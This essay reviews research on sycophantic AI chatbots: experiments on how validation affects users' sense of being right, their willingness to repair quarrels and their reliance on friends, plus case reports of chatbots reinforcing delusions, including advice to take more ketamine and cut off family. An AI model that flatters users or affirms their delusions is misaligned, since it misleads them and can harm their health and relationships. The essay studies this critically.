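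The example has a right answer, 50, but in the experiments the researchers made up the scores, so a participant's opinion of her ability couldn't be tested against how well she really estimated weights or heights. The task can show that people weigh good and bad news unequally, but not whether this makes them less accurate. Extra weight on bad news might even improve accuracy for people who start out overrating themselves. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, which used a movement task with a measurable standard, participants consistently overestimated their skill and blamed outside causes for some of their own errors.

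### Good news about things people can't change

Older research found the opposite bias. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their risk of misfortunes such as robbery, showed them the average risk for people like them, and asked them to estimate again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than they had expected than when it was higher. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, list similar results for feedback about intelligence, personality and physical traits. In *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits*, participants received feedback from people they had met face to face and still changed their self-ratings more when it was flattering.

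Müller-Pinzler and colleagues propose that the two biases serve different purposes. Nobody can become more intelligent during an experiment, so people can protect their self-image only by discounting bad news. When they think they can do better on the next question, bad news is useful. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in how much people care about the result, since few people mind being bad at guessing an animal's weight. If the explanation is right, the woman would resist her friend's verdict more if he called her selfish than if he told her to give more notice next time.

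Critics have argued that the good-news bias is a statistical artifact, because good news about a misfortune is always a lower number and people might respond more to lower numbers. Burton and colleagues (2022) reported that people did this even for neutral events, where neither direction is good news. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, repeated the test with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no difference between responses to lower and higher numbers (p = .74). They also argue that Burton and colleagues' own data don't support the effect. But of the four additional analyses they list for the pooled data, one showed the effect and the other three narrowly missed statistical significance, so those data don't rule it out.

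Desirable events help separate the two explanations because good news about them means a higher number. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, found that people favored good news about these events too. But *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* describes one study in which people responded more to bad news about desirable events, as the critics would predict, and another that found no bias. Sharot co-wrote the original study, so her replies aren't independent. It remains uncertain how general the bias is.

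Expecting an audience can make people more even-handed about risks. Garrett and colleagues told 19 people they would have to give a speech that a panel would judge, and told 16 others they would write an essay nobody would judge. While they waited, both groups did the misfortune task. The essay group favored good news. The speech group took in more bad news than the essay group and about as much good news, so it showed no such bias. In a second study, of 28 firefighters on duty, those who felt more anxious took in more bad news.

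Garrett's experiment is the best evidence here that expecting to be judged by other people can reduce a bias, although it concerns the risk of events like burglary rather than anyone's conduct. It also seems to conflict with the Lübeck speech experiment, in which social stress made people more receptive to good news. However, Garrett's participants were still waiting to speak, while the Lübeck participants had finished. People may look out for bad news while they expect to be judged and comfort themselves afterward, but the two tasks are too different to be sure.

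### Do people discount flattery from a computer?

If the woman knows that her chatbot flatters her, she may give its approval less weight. The closest evidence is *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs* (Mayer, Schröder and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 64 students four kinds of estimation question and warned them that the computer might raise their scores on one kind and lower them on another. After each score on those two kinds, the students said whether they thought the computer had changed it. When they thought it had, they adjusted their opinion of themselves only about half as much as when they accepted the score.

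If the chatbot approves of everything, her learning rate for its praise should be zero, so discounting by half isn't enough. If she halves her rate for good news, from 0.25 to 0.125, a stream of 60s still takes her to 60, but she needs 19 of them instead of nine to get within a point of it.

Honest reactions from other people would limit the damage, but the chatbot's replies could outnumber them. Suppose she hears as many 40s as 60s from people and applies her usual learning rates to them, but halves the rate for the chatbot's 60s. Her estimate settles at about 52 if she gets one chatbot reply for every human reaction, and at about 56 if she gets five.

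People may also discount the replies that correct them. The students in Mayer and colleagues' study blamed the computer more often when their scores were worse than expected, and this tendency was stronger in those with higher self-esteem. *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory* reports something similar in a task where participants identified emotions from actors' faces. Participants found the actors more credible after learning that their own answer was right, and less credible after learning that it was wrong.

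A chatbot user should discount praise more than criticism. If she has the same habit as these participants, she will dismiss a rare objection as a computer error and believe the compliments.

Mayer and colleagues didn't test flattery itself. Their students decided for themselves which scores to blame on the computer and were more suspicious of extreme ones, so they may have learned less from those scores partly because they found them implausible. In a better test, researchers would tell a random subset of participants that the source praises everyone, then check whether those participants ignore its praise completely.

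Even a user who learns to ignore the flattery may have trouble undoing its effects. Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, had 99 people do the estimation task twice, up to a day apart. In the first session, people formed each opinion of their ability from 20 scores. In the second, the researchers secretly reversed the scores, so people now seemed bad at the questions they had seemed good at, and vice versa. Their learning rates were much lower than in the first session, for both good and bad news, and their confidence in their self-assessments fell only slightly.

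## What does one conversation with a validating AI change?

In three experiments with 2,405 US adults, Cheng and colleagues found that people who read a validating reply about a quarrel felt more in the right, and less willing to make up, than people who read a critical one. These experiments are much closer to the woman's situation than the estimation tasks are, because they concern how people treated someone else. But no participants received a neutral reply, so the difference could come from the validation, the lack of criticism, or both. Experiments that include a neutral or no-chat comparison have had mixed results.

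### Imagined conflicts and real ones

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. In one, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother at a birthday dinner that it was her aunt who really raised her. Reddit readers had found the writer at fault in all four, while GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants didn't know either verdict.

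Each participant read one reply, either GPT-4o's defense of the writer or a critical version in the same style, which GPT-4o had based on a Reddit reader's arguments. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how right their own behavior had been. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. These last three ratings together measured willingness to repair.

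The third experiment used people's own conflicts. Applicants had to remember one very similar to an example the researchers gave, such as going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner, or leaving a sibling off a party list. About half had no such conflict. The other 800 or so discussed theirs with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Both versions were polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

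The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. These averages are approximate because they combine the published differences with rounded percentages.

| Experiment | In the right, after criticism | In the right, after validation | Willing to repair, after criticism | Willing to repair, after validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | 3.3 | 5.3 (+62%) | 5.2 | 3.7 (-28%) |
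| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source (801 people) | 3.6 | 5.1 (+43%) | 4.9 | 3.9 (-21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | 4.2 | 5.2 (+25%) | 4.9 | 4.4 (-10%) |

The percentages depend on where the scale starts. If it had run from 0 to 6, the same answers in the live chat would have been a 33% increase in feeling right instead of 25%. It is safer to think of the effect as one step out of a possible six.

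That is half the effect in the first experiment, but validated participants felt about equally right in all three. The difference comes from participants who got critical replies, whose ratings were 3.3 when the conflict was imaginary and 4.2 when it was their own. People may defend their own conduct harder than a stranger's, or know things about it that the AI doesn't. Many of those describing their own conflicts may also have done nothing wrong, because the researchers looked for real conflicts in which either side could have a point, whereas a crowd had condemned the conduct in the imagined ones.

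People who received validation about their own conflict felt as much in the right as those who received it about an imaginary one, but they were more willing to repair the relationship, perhaps because they had a real one to lose. The woman might likewise believe she was entitled to cancel and still call her brother. The researchers only asked people what they should do, though, and didn't check whether anyone apologized.

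The messages participants wrote to the other person were the closest thing to observed behavior. After a critical reply from the AI, 75% of these messages included an apology or admission of fault, and 50% still did after a validating one. The messages must come from the imagined conflicts, because participants in the live chat wrote only about their impression of the AI. Participants were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly reflect which verdict they had accepted. They also wrote the messages before giving their ratings, so defending themselves in writing may have made some of them surer that they were right.

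In the live conversations, the validating version mentioned the other person less often than the critical version did. It was also much less likely to bring up that person's point of view, doing so in fewer than one in ten replies. If the woman's chatbot never asks what her brother was counting on, she is less likely to wonder about the van. Leaving out the other person might matter as much as the verdict itself, but the experiment can't separate the two because the same version did both.

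### The same words from a person

In the first experiment, a warm, chatty tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the second, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had, which made no significant difference either. The harm therefore seems to come from what the reply says. A stranger who gave the same reply would probably do as much harm, though strangers affirm people less often.

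Participants trusted the reply more and thought it was better when they believed a person had written it. Their trust in the writer's integrity was about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 7, but the reply influenced them no more than when they believed an AI had written it. A label that says "written by AI" might therefore lower users' trust in a flattering reply without protecting their judgment. The supposed person was a stranger, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to validation from a friend who knows them and their brother.

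Validation had a stronger effect on participants who considered the source objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that flattery does more harm when people mistake it for a neutral opinion. That is plausible, but participants judged the source's objectivity after reading its reply, and they may have called it objective because the reply had convinced them.

In the live chat, participants didn't seem to notice that the validating AI was biased. About 7% of those who talked to it spontaneously described it as objective or fair, compared with 8% for the critical AI. In the first and third experiments, the validating AI also had a modest advantage: people trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

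### Validation or missing criticism?

The critical AI condemned every user, whatever they had done, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from validation and how much from criticism. A third group, who discussed their own conflicts with an AI that took no side, could have helped separate the two. If they had rated themselves at 4.2, like the people who were criticized, validation would account for the whole gap. If they had rated themselves at 5.2, like the people who were validated, criticism would account for all of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also object that the experiments can't show how talking to the AI compares with making up one's mind without it.

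Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. For example, if the woman admits to canceling on her brother and hears no objection, she may well conclude that she did nothing wrong.

The critical AI was also much harsher than anything on the market. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models sided with users about as often as the validating AI did. A company that made its chatbot less sycophantic would probably aim for something between the validating and critical AIs, so users might change less than these experiments suggest.

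Whether the missing comparison matters depends on whom the chatbot replaces. If the woman would otherwise have talked to a friend who thinks she was wrong, the gap between validation and criticism is a reasonable measure of what changes, whichever of them causes it. If she would have told nobody, or a friend who listens without taking sides, the gap probably overstates the change.

A similar question came up in letters in *Science* in July 2026. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted that the experiments show a causal effect but questioned the method. Meng's main objection, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is the familiar one that strangers' and experts' answers are a poor guide to everyday relationships. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because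 people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider all at once. The exchange was mainly about how often humans affirm each other, so it didn't settle what a neutral AI would have done in the experiments.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who led the *Science* study, are among the co-authors. For the neutral version, the team had GPT-4o write a reply without telling it to take a side, then used a second pass to remove any remaining validation. Participants in one of their experiments rated the sycophantic AI much higher than the neutral one for recognizing their strengths, so they evidently didn't see the neutral replies as equally strong approval.

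In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, the team tested whether a single conversation with the sycophantic AI made people think worse of the other person in a conflict. Compared with the neutral AI, it didn't make them blame that person more or feel less inclined to take that person's perspective. The researchers had committed to their plan in advance, so the result is harder to dismiss as a product of selective analysis.

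The study was probably large enough to detect an effect like those in the *Science* experiments. The confidence intervals from the live chat experiment imply that validation, compared with criticism, raised people's sense of being right by about 0.6 standard deviations and lowered their willingness to repair by about 0.25. If its 1,099 participants were split into two equal groups, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect as small as the second.

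This suggests that much of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the criticism. But the two teams measured different things. An AI could strengthen the woman's belief that canceling was fine without affecting whether she thinks her brother behaved badly. To settle the matter, researchers would need to repeat the live chat with all three kinds of AI and ask the original questions about being right and making up.

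Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then asked them about a friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had already discussed the matter enough (a difference of 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (0.18). These effects are small, and the researchers didn't track whether people went on to have the conversation. But if the woman feels she has talked the quarrel through, she may not tell the friend who could have corrected her, even if the chatbot didn't change her opinion of the quarrel.

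It is also unclear whether people trust validation or merely dislike criticism. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a small experiment in which trust ratings averaged 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced people's opinions and 4.56 for one that opposed them. However, when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People may therefore return to a chatbot they don't consider the best adviser.

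### Political opinions and everyday choices

The clearest evidence that validation itself can change people's minds comes from experiments on political views. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as PsyPost describes it, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with an ordinary version, another with one that validated their views, and a third with one that questioned their views. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their position and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

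People held more extreme views and were more certain of them after talking to a validating chatbot, and the reverse was true after talking to one that challenged them. A chatbot that challenges people can therefore moderate their opinions, at least on average and in the short term, even though they consider it highly biased. If quarrels work the same way, both explanations of the gap in the *Science* experiments are partly right.

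However, the chatbots in these experiments were instructed to validate. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and that the instructed ones shifted attitudes only in some cases. They also cite a study of opinions about self-driving cars in which a sycophantic chatbot left attitudes largely unchanged.

The validating chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People were assigned to chatbots at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent. If one group rates itself higher than another, at least one of them is misjudging itself. Unusually, researchers can identify this mistake without testing anyone's intelligence. But in a three-week trial comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant increase in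 such self-ratings, so the effect may depend on the comparison or the topic.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment comparing chatbot conversations with no conversation. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten economic or social choices, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. The ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, leaving those with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. A chatbot told to flatter more moderated people's choices less, but it didn't push people significantly further apart than no chat did.

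Few experts expected this result. Of 249 researchers the team surveyed, 82% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further toward their initial leanings. The likely explanation is that the chatbot's information influenced people more than its flattery did. A chatbot that has heard only the woman's side of a quarrel has less information to offer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sycophancy doesn't always distort decisions, but weaker evidence about family quarrels.

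### What "more certain" shows when nobody knows who was right

In the imagined conflicts, participants who felt more in the right were moving away from the verdict of Reddit readers, which may have been wrong but at least provided a standard. The live chat had no such standard. One person, for example, had not told a partner about an ex's art show. Nobody asked the partner about it, and nobody knew whether the person had behaved badly.

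Participants were also assigned to an AI at random, so each verdict was equally likely whether they had been in the right or in the wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1). People who thought less of themselves after the critical chat had learned nothing from its verdict, just as the others had learned nothing from praise, although some of the critical AI's arguments may have made them notice something they had overlooked. The one-point gap shows how far people follow a verdict that contains no information about what they did.

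On average, the two groups should have behaved about equally well, just as they should have been about equally intelligent. Their ratings of themselves differed by a point, so they can't both have been right. But the gap alone doesn't show which group was mistaken.

The validated group may have rated themselves too highly, but the evidence is weak. If fault in a quarrel is always divided between two people, so that one deserves a 6 for being in the right when the other deserves a 2, the correct average across both sides is 4. If participants were also at fault as often as the people they had quarreled with, their own average should have been about 4. Those who received criticism averaged 4.2, and those who received validation averaged 5.2. But both people in a quarrel can behave reasonably, and the researchers' examples all involved upsetting someone unintentionally, so participants may have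 deserved more than a 4. Even if a group's average was correct, individuals in it could still have been wrong about whether they owed an apology.

When a question has a right answer, researchers can tell whether added confidence is deserved. On such tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used the ordinary chatbot became more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations) as well as more confident (by 0.14). In the number puzzle from Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who never found the rule became more confident with a chatbot that confirmed their guesses. Someone who saw only the confidence ratings couldn't have told the first group's progress from the second group's mistake, and anyone interpreting the live chat is in the same position.

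Researchers could learn more by recruiting both people in a quarrel. If the woman and her brother each talked to a validating AI, and each came away certain that the other was mostly to blame, at least one of them would be wrong. Researchers could count such pairs without deciding who was at fault.

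## What changes after weeks or years of agreement?

How much correction people lose over weeks or years depends on whether they consult a chatbot instead of each other or in addition to each other. Suppose the woman gives the chatbot's approval no weight. By the earlier figures, she judges 150 of 200 quarrels correctly if she tells her friend about all of them, and 100 if she tells him about none. If she stops telling him about one in five, she has to guess about those 40, and her total falls to 140.

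Ibrahim and colleagues have come closest to testing which of these happens. Between January and April 2026, they ran five experiments with 3,075 US adults, and one lasted three weeks.

### Going to a friend for sympathy

The first experiment compared the support people want from each other with the support they want from AI. Its 228 participants described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be. Some imagined talking to someone close to them, and others imagined talking to an AI. Those who imagined a person placed much more importance on understanding and care (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations) and on validation and recognition of their strengths (0.64). The two groups placed equal importance on practical advice and new perspectives.

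In the second experiment, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. Participants rated the sycophantic version higher for understanding and care (0.54) and for validation (0.73), the two kinds of support that people mainly want from each other. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly, even though the researchers had designed only the neutral version to present several points of view.

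The woman probably visits her friend for sympathy, not to hear that she was wrong. While sympathizing, he mentions that her brother had turned down a van. If the chatbot has already given her sympathy, she has less reason to visit and may never hear about the van.

The third experiment fits this explanation. After one sycophantic conversation, people felt they had talked enough and expected talking to a confidant to take more effort. Both effects were slightly larger (by 0.03 standard deviations) when the researchers counted only friends and relatives, not romantic partners. A partner who lives with her will probably hear about the quarrel anyway, but she has to decide to call a friend.

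### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Three groups had twelve conversations each with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging AI, and a fourth group had no AI. Participants picked from 16 topics, which the researchers had built around questionable choices such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The trial concentrated on situations where validation could do harm, so its effects may be larger than those of everyday use.

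The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. Effects are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means the sycophantic group scored lower.

| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | -0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | -0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling better understood by people than by the AI | -0.25 | Yes |
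| Feeling understood by people | -0.08 | No |
| Time spent with others | -0.03 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | No (p = .08) |

The statistically significant effects are small. Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference equivalent to one person in five answering one point lower. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI made no difference. The preference for human advisers shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, which left people nearly as inclined to ask the sycophantic AI as their friends and family.

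The result for people's satisfaction with their social lives is also less certain than the others, because the researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory. They measured it in surveys during the trial, which the group without an AI didn't take, so it's unclear whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people were comparing their friends with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The two groups felt about equally understood by other people, so the gap was smaller mainly because the sycophantic group felt better understood by the AI. The researchers estimate that the smaller gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This is plausible, but the cause could run the other way, because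 a disappointing week with friends might also make someone feel that the chatbot understands her better.

The sycophantic AI affected people with many close ties about as much as it affected people with few, so a strong social network gave no detectable protection.

### Lost contact or inflated belief?

These results suggest that people lose contact with those who might correct them more than they gain certainty. After three weeks, the sycophantic group was no more certain of its views than the neutral group and no lower in intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one might be wrong. It was more certain than the challenging group, so criticism may lower certainty more than validation raises it. The single-conversation study of 1,099 people also found no increase in how much participants blamed the other person.

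The researchers estimated that feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift toward the sycophantic AI as an adviser, while increased certainty didn't explain it. The woman could therefore turn to the chatbot more often because she feels understood, without becoming more convinced that she is always right.

However, people in the trial spent about as much time with others as before, even though they expected to confide less. That measure may miss what matters here, since the woman could see her friend every week but stop mentioning her quarrels. Researchers would have to record what friends talk about, which is much harder than asking how many hours they spent together.

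The lack of an effect on belief isn't conclusive either. A general measure of humility might not detect that the woman had become surer about one quarrel. The AI started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, whereas a commercial chatbot may remember that she called her brother manipulative last week and build on it. The sycophantic group was also more inclined than the neutral group to act on the AI's advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others. She might therefore treat her brother worse without becoming more certain that he deserves it.

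Outside an experiment, people also choose their own chatbots. In the fifth experiment, just over half of the participants preferred the sycophantic AI. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so some people evidently value correction and can recognize it. But the people most drawn to validation will probably get the most of it, and a trial that assigns chatbots at random can't show what happens to them in particular.

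The trial was also short, at three weeks. Of the participants' reactions to the conversations, only feeling understood by the AI grew over that time, and it grew faster in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years. They found no difference in emotional well-being between the three AI groups, in line with some other trials of similar length. Surveys link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but this may be because anxious people have more they want to talk about.

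### Why bosses get yes-men

Chatbots like these have been widely available for only about four years. The best comparison for longer periods is people who were surrounded by agreement before chatbots existed, especially those in charge of others.

A boss can end up with flatterers without wanting any. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* illustrates the model with a boss who wants to know the best price for a new product and privately guesses $10. An employee can find a better answer by doing research, which suggests $16. Nobody will learn the ideal price, so the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close his answer comes to her own.

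If the employee doesn't know her guess, he should report $16. They are both estimating the same price, so his best estimate of it is also his best prediction of her guess. But if he learns over lunch that she has $10 in mind, he will get a better evaluation by reporting something close to $10. He will also have a reason to spend his time finding out what she thinks instead of studying the market. She then hears her own opinion repeated and learns nothing about the price.

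The boss could stop rewarding answers that match hers, but the employee would then have less reason to do the research. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports. Overcoming Bias objects instead that a sensible boss in the model would hide her opinion until the employee had reported, while real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation it offers is that these bosses have superiors of their own, who would think less of a boss whose subordinates disagreed with her.

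A developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings may want accurate advice and still end up rewarding agreement, as the boss does. A user who rates advice about her own quarrel often has only her opinion to compare it with, and she has usually revealed that opinion in her question.

### What flattery does to chief executives

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied how flattery affects the person who receives it. In January 2001 the researchers began surveying the chief executives of US companies with more than $100 million in sales, along with directors and senior managers who dealt with them. The final sample included 451 chief executives and 3,135 of these directors and managers.

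The colleagues reported how often they had exaggerated their praise or agreement during the past year. On average, each had overstated a chief executive's insight into a strategic issue 3.6 times and expressed more agreement than he felt 3.3 times. The researchers sent surveys to about 13 colleagues for each chief executive who responded. If all 13 exaggerated at the average rate, a typical chief executive heard roughly two such remarks a week. A chatbot user could easily hear that many in one conversation.

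Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident about their strategic judgment and leadership (a correlation of 0.24). Each chief executive and his colleagues rated his abilities against those of other chief executives, and the researchers measured overconfidence by how far his own rating exceeded his colleagues' average rating.

Flattery had almost no relationship with what the colleagues really thought of the chief executive's ability (a correlation of -0.03). It was nearly useless as evidence of their opinion, like approval from a chatbot that approves of everyone. The weak correlation also makes it unlikely that flattered executives seemed overconfident only because their colleagues privately rated them lower, so the difference must have come mainly from how the executives rated themselves.

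The researchers then tracked each company's strategy over the next two years, including its spending on research and advertising and its range of products. When a company was doing worse than its competitors, an overconfident chief executive was less likely to change strategy. Companies that changed less later performed worse, and their boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive. Among struggling companies, the researchers estimate that one standard deviation more flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64%, for example from 10% to about 16%.

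Colleagues told the flattered executives about poor results, new competitors and dissatisfied investors as often as they told anyone else, so lost contact doesn't explain why these executives were slow to act. Park and colleagues think the executives heard the warnings but blamed the market, or the managers who had carried out the strategy. If a similar process affects chatbot users over several years, the woman could keep seeing her friend, hear all his objections, and still dismiss them. The three-week trial found no sign of this, but it may have been too short.

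Earlier research suggests why executives believe the praise. People easily recognize flattery of others but are less suspicious when they are flattered themselves. They search their memory for past successes that support a compliment, and question it less if they have heard it from several people. Some flatterers also disguise praise as a request for advice.

Others stick to the truth but leave part of it out. One manager the researchers interviewed had praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The manager didn't mention that the whole industry was recovering, which might have been the main reason for the turnaround. Chandra and colleagues' truthful but sycophantic chatbot misleads its users in the same way.

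Chief executives who more often sought advice from executives who weren't their friends, or whose professional background differed from their own, made more strategic changes. But executives who are already open to change may also seek more such advice, so the advice may explain only part of the difference.

The same problem affects the whole study, because nobody assigned flattery at random. Vain executives might attract more of it. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for a measure of narcissism and, for the 313 executives with data from two consecutive years, their earlier overconfidence. Neither adjustment changed the results. This makes reverse causation less likely, but the executives may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

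### How chatbot users differ from executives

Chief executives have power, and their flatterers want something from them. In the study, executives with more prestigious connections received more flattery, particularly from colleagues with less prestige. Earlier work by two of the researchers found that flattery made chief executives more likely to recommend the flatterer for a seat on another company's board. A chatbot flatters people without seeking favors, including people who have none to give. Its developer may profit when they keep using it, but that motive is harder to notice during a conversation.

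This difference could make chatbot flattery either more or less harmful. An executive has an obvious reason to suspect a subordinate's praise, while the woman may think a machine has no reason to lie to her. But executives respect the opinions of other business leaders. Park and colleagues found that once they accounted for flattery from colleagues, favorable press coverage no longer predicted which executives would be slow to change strategy, perhaps because executives don't consider journalists experts on strategy. If the woman doesn't consider a chatbot an expert on her family, its praise may also have little effect on her.

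Executives also get regular financial results. These are ambiguous, since a company can do badly for many reasons, but some overconfident executives eventually lose their jobs because of them. The woman gets no such regular feedback on how she treats her brother. If he stops inviting her to things, she may not learn why, and a chatbot can suggest an explanation that suits her.

### Delusions after weeks of conversation

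In the most serious reports, people developed delusions over weeks of talking to a chatbot. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, and press reports link serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and uses simulations to show how such a spiral could happen.

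Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, who might otherwise have contradicted him. Ketamine can also distort one's sense of reality, so the chatbot may not have been the only cause.

Torres eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him. So did Allan Brooks, another user, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both still continued to spiral, like some of the wary users in the simulations.

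In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard gives a more detailed medical account of another case, that of a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. The man started using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He was convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

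As his behavior became more erratic, he voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where staff treated him with benzodiazepines against his will. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness that could explain the episode. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

Østergaard thinks the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is consistent with that view, but mania often first appears in early adulthood, and it makes people talk more, sleep less and take on grand projects. The man's heavy use of ChatGPT may therefore have been partly an early symptom. His recovery also doesn't show whether ChatGPT led to his delusions, because manic episodes usually end.

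### The hospital count

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* is the most recent systematic count of AI psychosis cases. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched health records from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and kept those of patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. They judged that 28 of the 73 patients who met their criteria had AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their records contained no evidence that they had talked to an AI.

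Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode, but AI did not necessarily cause all of these episodes. The Vanderbilt team also classified AI's role in each case, using categories explained in Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), an interview with a researcher who helped define them. AI is a "catalyst" if it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, and an "amplifier" if it worsens existing symptoms. The team rated AI as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases. Since 17 and 18 add up to 35, at least seven of the first-episode patients were in this category, so a first episode can evidently begin before AI makes it worse.

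The researchers also point out that most of the 28 cases appeared in the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a particularly sycophantic model. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o raised the risk. About 23 of the 40 months searched came after the release, so most cases would probably have fallen in that period even if the risk had never changed. More people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them.

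### Why cases can't show rates or causes

Vanderbilt had provided mental health care to 215,712 patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), which reported on the study when *JAMA Psychiatry* published it in October. Twenty-eight cases would be about one in 7,700 of those patients. This isn't the risk to chatbot users, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot, and most chatbot users aren't psychiatric patients.

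Medical records probably miss many cases too. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a similar search in Denmark of more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. But a search like this can find a chatbot conversation only if the patient mentioned it and staff wrote it down.

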